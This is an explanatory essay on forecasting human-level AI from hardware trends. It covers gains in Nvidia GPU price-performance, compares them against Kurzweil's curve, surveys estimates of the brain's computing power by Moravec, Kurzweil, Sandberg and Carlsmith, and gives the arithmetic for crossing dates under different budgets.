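Most of the gains in AI hardware came from using silicon differently. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed to draw images for games, contain thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different data. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, trace how Nvidia, the leading maker, adapted them to AI:

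- In 2016 Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit numbers, which are less exact than the usual 32-bit ones but need half the memory and less silicon. Neural networks tolerate the rounding. Later chips work with 8 bits and, since 2024, with 4, which allow only 16 different values.
- Also in 2016, stacked memory more than doubled the rate at which data could reach the processor.
- In 2017 came tensor cores, units that multiply small tables of numbers in one go. The first version did 64 multiplications and additions per clock tick.
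- In 2024 Nvidia joined two large chips in one package to act as a single processor, because the equipment that prints chips cannot expose a larger area at once.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2023 that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores was roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Moore's 1975 method shows how much each source of progress contributed. In Epoch AI's comparison, Nvidia's GB300 (2025) has about 200 times the performance of its P100 (2016). The comparison multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so switching to shorter numbers does not count as progress by itself. The transistor count rose from 15.3 billion to 208 billion, and the silicon area from 610 to roughly 1,600 square millimetres.

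| Source of growth, 2016 to 2025 | Factor | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| More silicon per processor | about 2.6 | Can continue by joining more chips, but each one costs money |
| More transistors per square millimetre | about 5.2 | Slowing |
| Tensor cores, faster clocks and other design changes | about 15 | Mostly a one-time gain |
| All together | about 200 | |

Ingenuity is again the largest factor, as it was in Moore's table, and again the hardest to repeat. Once most of a chip consists of circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, little of it remains to be converted to that use. Using shorter numbers offers a further gain not counted in this table, but their length can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 1. Del Sozzo and colleagues also consider continued gains of this kind implausible.

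The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation, so performance per dollar rose 37-fold. Nvidia's top processor also draws more power, up from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025, which adds to the cost of running and cooling it.

### Density, transistor costs and memory in 2025 and 2026

The density figures in the table imply a doubling about every four years, half the rate Moore forecast for components in 1975. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) collected the plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and found density gains from new manufacturing processes falling to about 30 percent and then to little more than 10 percent for the process due in 2025. Designers were also achieving less of each process's theoretical density. Apple's chips had reached 91 to 99 percent of it in earlier generations, but only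 78 percent in the one introduced in 2020.

TSMC began volume production with the new process, called N2, at the end of 2025, and advertised a density gain of around 15 percent. The cost per transistor falls only if the price of a finished wafer rises by less than the density does. Press reports have put the price of an N2 wafer at about $30,000, compared with about $20,000 for the previous generation. At those prices, each transistor costs around 30 percent more. Customers still buy N2 chips because their transistors use less power, but Moore's 1965 argument that packing in more components makes each one cheaper no longer holds for the most advanced logic chips.

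Kurzweil's date for the end of Moore's law was roughly right if the law means that transistor density doubles every two years at falling cost. But density was still increasing in 2026.

Memory became more expensive in 2026 because AI data centres bought so much of it that chips ran short. This raised the prices of phones and personal computers. Such a shortage can end when manufacturers build more factories, so it is poor evidence of a technical limit, but it does affect how much computing power $1,000 buys in a given year.

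### Measured price-performance since 2000

No single series covers the whole period. For ordinary processors, Epoch AI cites a long-run estimate of a tenfold gain every 7.7 years, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch AI leaves out graphics processors from before 2006 because they could not run general programs and their makers rarely published comparable speeds.

| Hardware | Period | Arithmetic | Doubling time of performance per dollar |
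|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| 91 of these GPUs (Epoch AI) | to 2021 | 16-bit | 2.3 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| The same | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 years |
| The same, models with few 64-bit units | 2008–2025 | 64-bit | 14 years |
| AI chips sold, weighted by spending (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | Operations times bits | 1.7 years |

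Improvement per dollar depends heavily on numerical precision. Scientists who simulate the weather or nuclear weapons often need 64-bit numbers, and many of these chips have barely improved per dollar at that precision. Even the 32-bit row slightly overstates the hardware's performance, because Nvidia's tensor cores use a shortened 19-bit format for 32-bit calculations.

The newest estimate of growth in performance per dollar is the fastest, at 49 percent a year, but it is based on only twelve quarters of data. Epoch AI found that growth was 6 percent a year until mid-2024, and that performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation. The statistical range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes the 16-bit rate since 2007, so it is too early to say that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave 49 percent in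 November 2026.

All these series use the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications. Programs reach those speeds only if memory delivers data fast enough, and memory bandwidth per dollar has improved by just 5 to 8 percent a year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Profit margins also affect the figures. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 on Epoch AI's measure, largely because Google pays its manufacturing partners' price, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Stronger competition could therefore make computation cheaper for a few years without any technical progress.

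### A 2025 chip against Kurzweil's curve

If computation per dollar doubles every 2 to 2.5 years, it grows between 1,400-fold and 8,200-fold from 2000 to 2026. Kurzweil's curve rises 440,000-fold over the same period, even without his hundredfold discount for neural-network calculations.

A single chip gives a more direct comparison. Epoch AI's figures imply that the GB300 cost about $42,000 in 2025, or $22,500 in 2000 dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues list 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the closely related B300, and their 8-bit figure implies about 2,250 trillion at 16 bits. Epoch AI gives 80 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. For 2025, the curve predicts 5 × 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 with the discount, or 5 × 10^14 without it. The discounted figure is the appropriate comparison for the 4-bit and 16-bit operations because they run on circuits built for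 neural networks.

| Arithmetic | Operations per second per $1,000 (2000 dollars) | Kurzweil's curve for 2025 | Shortfall | Year the curve reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 6 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^16 | 80 times | 2019 |
| 16-bit | 1 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^16 | 500 times | 2016 |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 3.6 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^14 | 140 times | 2018 |

In the comparison most favourable to Kurzweil, the chip falls short of the curve by a factor of 80, or about six years. That factor doubles if one neural-network calculation means a multiplication plus an addition, which manufacturers count as two operations. Including the cost of the rest of the computer widens the gap further, because Kurzweil plotted whole machines and Epoch AI's prices cover only the processor module.

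The gap also lasts six years on Kurzweil's own schedule, which has very short doubling times. At the measured pace of one doubling every 1.7 years, chips need almost eleven years to make up a factor of 80. They would reach the curve's 2025 level around 2036, when the curve would be much further ahead.

The 32-bit row roughly fits the twentieth century's average growth rate, so it need not reflect a failure of progress. Growth at that rate from Kurzweil's value for 2000 would have given about 10^13 by 2025, and the chip's ordinary arithmetic is within a factor of three of that. Its 4-bit operations are another 175 times cheaper because they use specialised circuits and shorter numbers. A forecaster can reasonably extend the long-run rate for some years, but has much less reason to expect a second gain like the one from specialisation.

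## Estimating how much computation a human brain performs

Moravec's best-known estimate of the brain's computation is 10^14 operations per second, and Kurzweil's is 2 × 10^16, which is 200 times higher. They differ mainly because Moravec estimated the computation needed to match what a piece of brain tissue does, while Kurzweil counted the signals that could pass between brain cells.

The brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron receives signals from other neurons and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to thousands more. It passes its signal to each of them at a contact called a synapse. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and much of learning consists of changes in their strength.

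### Matching a function or simulating the parts

People are bad at long division. Moravec wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that tens of billions of neurons process only about one digit a second. A program that simulated all those neurons would need trillions of operations to produce that digit, while a pocket calculator needs only a handful to produce the same correct digit.

A program that only has to match the results of brain tissue can use whatever method suits the computer, but writing it requires knowing what those results are, and for most of the brain nobody knows this in any detail. Simulating the neurons requires knowing only how each one responds and what it connects to, but the simulation has to reproduce every roundabout way in which the brain does things. Estimates based on function therefore tend to be lower than estimates based on simulation. Human-level AI requires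 only the function, so a low estimate can be right even if no simulation could run on so little hardware.

### Moravec's estimates of 1976

Moravec first compared human vision with his laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe using simple image operations, such as subtracting from each point the average brightness of its surroundings.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the image as a million points.
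2. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that analyses images, is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation. He assumed that it applies a thousand operations to each image.
3. The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second on whole images, or 10^10 on single points.
4. The PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 65,536 points, so a million points would take 160 seconds. It was therefore 1.6 million times too slow.

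Moravec then reduced the gap tenfold, because a program doesn't have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. The PDP-10 ran about a million instructions a second, so this reduction lowered the estimate for vision alone from about 1.6 × 10^12 instructions a second to about 1.6 × 10^11.

Moravec's second estimate used information theory. He measured a machine's power by the number of different states it could move to in a given time, expressed in bits, where one bit is a choice between two possibilities. If each of 40 billion neurons can either fire or not fire in each thousandth of a second, the brain generates 4 × 10^13 bits a second. The PDP-10 generated at most 10^7. The brain was again a few million times more powerful, and Moravec settled on a round factor of a million.

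The two results agree less well than they seem to. Moravec's formula gives 1,000 bits a second only if a neuron has a 50% chance of firing in each millisecond, but real neurons are silent most of the time. Carlsmith (2020) used average rates of about one spike a second or less in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. At one spike a second, Moravec's formula gives about 11 bits a second per neuron, which reduces the total to roughly 5 × 10^11 bits a second, nearly ninety times lower.

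### The retina as a yardstick

In the 1980s Moravec replaced these calculations with one based on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its neurons turn the raw image into reports of edges and movement before anything reaches the brain. Robot vision programs do a similar job, so the retina allows a direct comparison between tissue and computer instructions. The 1998 version by Moravec goes as follows:

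1. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports whether there is an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina repeats this about ten times a second, which makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so it needs about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

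Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, used the same billion operations for the retina but a smaller multiplier. He recalls that he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 for the whole brain. Later surveys often attribute 10^14 to the book, but that figure is from the 1990s. Getting 10^13 requires the brain to have 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. His own 1998 counts, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000 and a total of 10^12. The choice of multiplier can therefore change the result a hundredfold, even with the same estimate for the retina.

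Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time.

Moravec's measurements are rough as well. In 1998 he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and in 2000 as two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick. The second description makes the brain about 50,000 times as large as the retina, not 100,000. But he had also raised the number of instructions per detection to "a few hundred", so his total changed little. He called the calculation a "risky extrapolation". The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made his own retina calculation in 1989 and got between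 10^12 and 10^14.

### Is the retina typical?

In the 1998 commentary that Hanson opened, Sandberg objected that the retina is highly optimized and unusually regular. It also has to be flat, which puts its neurons further apart, whereas the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing.

Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He thought his estimate of 10^14 could be too high, because vision is so important to survival, and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into ordinary tissue. The estimate could also be too low, because evolution may have found better designs where tissue did not have to be transparent.

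Sandberg also thought Moravec should have scaled by neuron count. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too small, but multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10^12 to 10^13 instructions a second, which is below Moravec's figure.

Moravec argued for estimating the brain's computation from its volume instead of its neuron count. Supporting two small neurons takes an animal about as many resources as supporting one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximize useful computation per unit of volume, not per cell. A large neuron with thousands of synapses may also perform as much computation as many small ones.

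The brain's anatomy supports Moravec's choice to scale by volume rather than by neuron count. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement and makes up only a tenth of the brain's mass. Most of these are tiny cells with about four inputs each. Scaling by neuron count would assign the cerebellum four fifths of the brain's computation, even though people with severe damage there usually keep most of their intellectual abilities. Volume is a better measure but still flawed, because close to half of the cerebrum (the largest part of the brain) is long-distance wiring. That could make Moravec's figure about twice too high, which is a small error for an estimate of this kind.

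Paul Hughes, another commentator, argued that Moravec had ignored microtubules, a scaffolding of tiny tubes inside each cell. If they take part in computation, he wrote, the estimate must rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had based his estimate on what a whole piece of tissue achieves, so it already included the contribution of anything inside the cells. Duch added that all cells with a nucleus have microtubules, which makes it hard to explain why thinking should depend on brains in particular.

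Moravec's answer is a good one for the retina. He made an exception in case the retina "provides results no one yet suspects", and physiologists have since found that it does more than he assumed. For example, some of its neurons compensate for the delay in vision by signalling the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the right place, whatever its speed. Carlsmith notes that recent neural-network models of retinal cells imply higher figures, though he considers them weak evidence. The retina also does little of the learning that the cortex does. If learning takes a lot of computation, an estimate based on detecting edges will leave that computation out.

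### Deep Blue and the memory check

One of Moravec's two checks on his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain used Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to a task as strange as chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the match supported his retina-based estimate.

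But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec obtained 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's computing power by his own brain estimate, so the check amounts to a judgment that the result looks reasonable. His 1988 estimate of 10^13 would give an efficiency of about 1/3, and Kurzweil's figure about 1/7,000. Human efficiency varies enormously from task to task, so it is hard to say which of these is implausible. Moravec put people's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second, which on his brain estimate is an efficiency below one part in 10^14.

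The computing power needed to beat a champion also depends on the program. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, on a personal computer. It examined about 8 million positions a second, compared with 200 million for Deep Blue. If Moravec had used that match, he would have had to assume a much lower efficiency to reach the same brain estimate. The chess results are compatible with 10^14 but also with most of the other estimates.

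Moravec's second check compared speed with memory. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so a machine could run through all its memory in about a second. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, which Sandberg thought fitted modelling experience, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which matches Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS. But there is no strong reason to expect this ratio in a brain, because it came from customers deciding whether to spend their next dollar on speed or on memory, and Moravec himself listed machines that depart widely from it, such as video processors and data libraries.

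### Kurzweil's count of connections

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He ignored the rest of the neuron's machinery because he thought most of it kept the cell alive and did not process information. He called the estimate "conservatively high".

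Of Kurzweil's three numbers, the 200 calculations per second for each connection is the easiest to dispute. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he gave a neuron's reset time as five milliseconds, which makes 200 close to the maximum rate at which a connection can act. At an average of one spike a second, his 10^14 connections would carry 10^14 signals a second, which is Moravec's number. The higher figure makes sense for a computer that recalculates every connection 200 times a second whether or not a signal has arrived. Many neural-network programs work roughly this way, because skipping idle connections is awkward on hardware built for multiplying large tables of numbers.

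Sandberg made his own estimate of this kind in 1998. He grouped the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about 100, each acting as a unit. He rounded the number of columns to 10^8 and assumed that each connects to 1 percent of the others, which gives 10^14 links. At 100 spikes a second per link and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 instructions a second. However, 30 billion divided by 100 is 3 × 10^8, and the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, so without the rounding he would have had 9 × 10^14 links and a total of nearly 10^17 instructions a second.

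Kurzweil later gave a range of figures, which Carlsmith collected. Two of those in the 2005 book are based on models of particular brain regions:

- Lloyd Watts and his colleagues had built working models of parts of the human hearing system. Scaled up to the whole brain, they imply 10^14 calculations a second.
- A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10^8 calculations a second, or 10,000 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons this makes 10^15.

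Kurzweil estimated that a simulation detailed enough to reproduce an individual's personality would need 10^19 calculations a second. He started from 10^16 signals a second and allowed 1,000 calculations for each, to cover the complicated ways signals interact on a neuron's branches. In 2012 he estimated the computation needed to imitate what he called pattern recognizers, small units of the cortex. At 3,000 calculations per cycle and 100 cycles a second, each would need 300,000 calculations a second, and the whole brain would need about 10^14.

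Kurzweil's estimate of the computation needed to match the function of brain tissue was therefore close to Moravec's. A 2009 essay from the Foresight Institute treats Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 operations a second as a cautious estimate for copying the brain's circuits by brute force. The essay attributes a much lower figure, 10^11, to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A top personal computer ran at that speed in 2007, and Minsky insisted that existing machines were already fast enough for human-level AI. He did not base this claim on measurements of the brain, but such measurements cannot rule it out, because a clever enough program might need far less computation than the brain uses.

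### How much detail a simulation needs

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated how much computation it would take to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. They used "emulation" to mean a one-to-one software model of a particular brain, built from a scan and accurate enough to behave like the original. They multiplied the number of items to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. In the simplest model they made an estimate for, 10^13 connections each need one operation 100 times a second, for a total of 10^15 operations per second.

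Their unit is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^18 |
| Voltages and electric currents in every part of every neuron | 10^22 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10^25 |
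| Every molecule | 10^43 |

The figure in the second row should probably be 10^19, the product of its inputs (10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second). Carlsmith also noticed the inconsistency.

The right row depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A program that emulates an old computer must reproduce the bits in the computer's memory but not the exact currents in its wires, because small changes in current do not change the bits. If the brain has a similar cut-off, for instance at the synapse, a programmer can replace everything below it with a simple rule. If it has none, no emulation will be faithful. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts expected to need a level between the second and fourth rows, a range that spans a factor of ten million.

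These emulation figures overstate the computation that human-level AI needs. An AI system only has to perform tasks as well as a person does, while an emulation also has to keep one person's memories and habits, and its builders have to include any detail they cannot show to be irrelevant.

Single neurons may be more complicated than the simple models suggest. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and found that they needed seven layers. Carlsmith calculates that running such a network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20 million times Moravec's estimate. When the team removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

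Carlsmith gives two reasons not to rely on this figure. A smaller network might do as well, as the team itself suggested. More importantly, predicting a system's behavior can take far more computation than the system performs. For example, meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though the hurricane couldn't be used as one.

Experience with small animals suggests that lack of knowledge limits brain simulation more than lack of computing power does. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. The map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly or in what way they respond. Still, in 2024 researchers built a basic spiking model of the fruit fly's brain from a map of its roughly 140,000 neurons,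 and it correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of estimating the FLOP/s that would be enough to match the brain's performance.

Joseph Carlsmith's main method is to multiply the number of spikes reaching the brain's synapses each second by the computation needed for each spike. He estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second in total. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, to cover both signaling and learning, and gets 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

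He checked whether accounting for the neuron's branches would substantially change this estimate. Adding up 1,000 inputs and computing whether the neuron fires takes about 1,010 FLOP, if the second step takes 10. Suppose instead that the neuron has ten branches, each of which combines 100 inputs and applies a small firing computation to the result, before the cell body does the same with the ten branch outputs. That takes 1,120 FLOP, only 11 percent more. But the total could be 100 or more times higher if a computer has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, even when no spike has arrived.

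Carlsmith's second method, which is also Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do. He gives it less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain and because researchers do not know everything the retina or the visual cortex does. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler applied the same idea to neural networks for recognizing images, transcribing speech and translating. His comparisons implied that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s had 10 to 1,000 times the capacity of a brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* also cites comparisons between AI and neural tasks which suggest that machines of that speed exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity".

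A third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful operation requires at least one erasure, the brain cannot perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks the computation needed to match the brain is unlikely to exceed this limit. If he is right, the last three rows of Sandberg and Bostrom's table include detail that the brain's performance does not depend on.

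The fourth method starts from how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, estimated this rate and multiplied it by the ratio of arithmetic to communication in some existing computers to get 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The ratio comes from a few machines built for other purposes, and Carlsmith had not checked the estimate closely.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He stresses that "enough" does not mean "equivalent". Someone who knows that a bridge across a river was built with 100,000 bricks can be confident that this many are enough, but cannot tell whether fewer would do. He also warns that his choice of experts may have favoured lower figures and that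 neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

Moravec's 10^14 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 both fall inside Carlsmith's main range. This agreement supports their estimates only moderately, because many of the estimates share inputs such as the number of synapses, and an error in the basic approach would affect them all. For an AI system that only has to match what the brain achieves, a forecaster can reasonably use 10^15, then repeat the calculation with 10^13 and 10^17 to see how much the forecast date changes.

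The table compares the estimates, though their units do not match exactly. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, the ratio of instructions to floating-point operations varied at least a hundredfold between computers.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Picture operations, vision only | 1.6 × 10^11 to 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1976 | Neurons changing state each millisecond | 4 × 10^13 (bits) |
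| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Spikes between cortical columns | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Connections at 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Models of brain regions | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulation of an individual personality | 10^19 |
| Minsky, according to the Foresight Institute | Belief that existing computers were enough | 10^11 |
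| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation, levels most experts favoured | 10^18 to 10^25 |
| Kurzweil, 2012 | Pattern recognizers in the cortex | 10^14 |
| AI Impacts | Communication within the brain | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Spikes through synapses, 1 to 100 FLOP each | 10^13 to 10^17 |

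## Setting a budget and calculating the date

Once a forecaster has a doubling time, a brain estimate and a budget, one line of arithmetic gives the crossing date:

crossing date = start year + doubling time × log2(brain estimate ÷ computation the budget buys in the start year)

The logarithm to base 2 is the number of doublings needed. For example, log2(8) is 3 because three doublings turn 1 into 8.

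In 1998 Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS and the computers available to AI programs at 500 MIPS. The ratio is 200,000, or 17.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Years needed | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17.6 | about 2016 |
| 18 months | 26.4 | about 2024 |
| 24 months | 35.2 | about 2033 |

Moravec believed that computers were doubling in power every year, which would give a date of 2016. However, he wrote that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Growing from 500 MIPS to that level in the 2020s requires an average doubling time of 15 to 22 months.

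Part of the difference comes from the starting point, since 500 MIPS was what a well-equipped researcher's machine could do. A home computer had closer to 100 MIPS, which adds 2.3 doublings. Moravec also left room for a considerable slowdown, even though he thought progress might speed up. He expected chips with more than 100,000 MIPS within about ten years, and then allowed some 22 years for the last thousandfold gain, or 26 months per doubling.

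### What moves the date

Changing the brain estimate or the budget by a given factor adds or removes a fixed number of doublings. The doubling time determines how many years those doublings take.

| Change | Doublings | Years at 12 months | Years at 18 months | Years at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate ten times higher | +3.3 | +3 | +5 | +7 |
| Moravec's 10^14 replaced by Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 | +7.6 | +8 | +11 | +15 |
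| Carlsmith's low figure of 10^13 replaced by his high one of 10^17 | +13.3 | +13 | +20 | +27 |
| Budget raised from $1,000 to $1 million | −10 | −10 | −15 | −20 |
| Budget raised from $1,000 to $1 billion | −20 | −20 | −30 | −40 |

With a billion-dollar budget, Moravec's forecast needs no doublings. If $1,000 bought 100 MIPS in 1998, a billion dollars bought 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the whole brain. His figures for supercomputers roughly agree, since he wrote that machines costing tens of millions of dollars could do a few million MIPS. Engineers would have struggled to make so many processors work together, but on price alone the crossing date for a billion-dollar machine was about 1998. The choice of budget therefore affects the date more than the dispute over the brain's computing power does.

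### Moravec's dates from the 1970s to 1998

In 1976 Moravec estimated the cost of a computer as powerful as a brain from the prices of its parts. A small processor called the LSI-11 sold for under $500 in large quantities, and enough memory to go with it would cost another $500. He thought the two together would be only somewhat less powerful than his laboratory's PDP-10, so that a million such computers, costing a billion dollars, would match a brain. He forecast that prices would fall a thousandfold, bringing the cost down to a million dollars in 1986.

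That starting price was far too low. Moravec later wrote that 1 MIPS, about the speed of a PDP-10, cost $1,000 in 1990. Working backwards from that price with the doubling times he published in 1998 gives less than a hundredth of a MIPS for $1,000 in 1976. The list of parts therefore made computing look around a hundred times cheaper than it was, an error of nearly seven doublings.

In 2004 Moravec described how his expectations had changed. He had first imagined connecting a million microprocessors within ten years, for a few billion dollars, in an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme. By the end of the 1970s he saw that nobody would fund this. He then thought an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a big enough supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he began to calculate when an ordinary computer would be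 powerful enough.

| Forecast | Brain estimate, operations per second | Budget | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s, as he recalled it | 10^12 | A few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| 1976 essay | 10^12 | $1 million | 1986 |
| End of the 1970s, as he recalled it | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | Before 2010 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | By 2030 |
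| 1998 article | 10^14 | $1,000 | Before 2030 |

In 2004 Moravec remembered the smaller budget in his 1988 book as $10,000, with a date of 2020 or 2030, but the book has $1,000. The book's dates for its two budgets are consistent, since going from $10 million to $1,000 takes 13.3 doublings, or 20 years at 18 months each.

Between the 1976 essay and the 1998 article, Moravec's predicted date moved about 44 years later. At 18 months per doubling, 15 of those years come from the thousandfold smaller budget, which depends on what he thought people would pay for and not on brains or chips. Another 10 come from the hundredfold larger brain estimate. Most of the rest comes from the low starting price and the rapid fall in prices that he expected in 1976.

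Moravec's predicted date for a $1,000 machine hardly changed between 1988 and 1998, although his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose tenfold. He explained that data from the 1990s showed the cost of computing falling faster than before, which made up for the higher target.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula above does not apply to his forecast. The crossing date is instead the year in which his fitted curve reaches the brain estimate. For 2 × 10^16 calculations per second the curve gives late 2023, and Kurzweil lists these dates:

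- One human brain for $1,000 around 2023, and for one cent around 2037.
- All human brains, which he counted as ten billion, for $1,000 around 2049, and for one cent around 2059.

Kurzweil's predictions in the text of the same essay are slightly more optimistic. He expected personal computers to match one brain "around 2020" and $1,000 of computing to match about a thousand brains by 2030, whereas the curve gives about 140 for that year. He also expected supercomputers to match one brain by 2010. He did not give a price for them, but on his curve that much computation would cost about $18 million in 2010.

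Kurzweil argued that even a brain estimate wrong by orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years. This is true on his curve, where a hundredfold higher estimate delays the $1,000 machine by only six years, to about 2030. Removing his hundredfold discount for neural-network calculations has the same effect. But if computation per dollar doubles every two years, a hundredfold higher estimate delays the machine by 13 years.

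Kurzweil's forecast for all human brains depends even more on acceleration. Going from one brain to ten billion takes 33 doublings, which he expects to take 26 years. At his curve's rate for 2000, a doubling every 1.2 years, they would take 40 years and end in the 2060s. At the average rate of the twentieth century, they would take 70 years.

### Why $1,000?

Moravec chose a price of about $1,000 for the computer inside a humanlike machine for economic reasons. He expected that by about 2008 supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to imitate a person, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for much less. Supercomputers were also needed for physical simulations that nothing else could do. He concluded that nobody would have an economic reason to build humanlike machines until they were cheaper than people.

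This argument supports a much larger budget than $1,000. In the 1998 commentary, Moravec put the cost of a researcher at $100,000 a year. A computer that did the same work for five years would be worth up to $500,000, less the cost of running it. That is 500 times his budget, or about nine doublings. At 18 months per doubling, the larger budget brings the date forward by about 13 years.

Moravec also expected manufacturers to train their robots' programs on central computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, and then copy the results into every robot. A budget of $1,000 suits the computer inside a robot but not the one on which developers create the program, and the developers' computer determines when human-level AI first exists.

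David Villa, another commentator on the 1998 paper, objected that a $20 million machine would be worth building because it would prove that human-level AI is possible, which some serious thinkers doubted. He pointed out that physicists spent far more on testing one theory of particles against another. He added that if a $20 million machine came close to human intelligence, one costing $30 or $40 million might exceed it and could then help to design cheaper and better machines.

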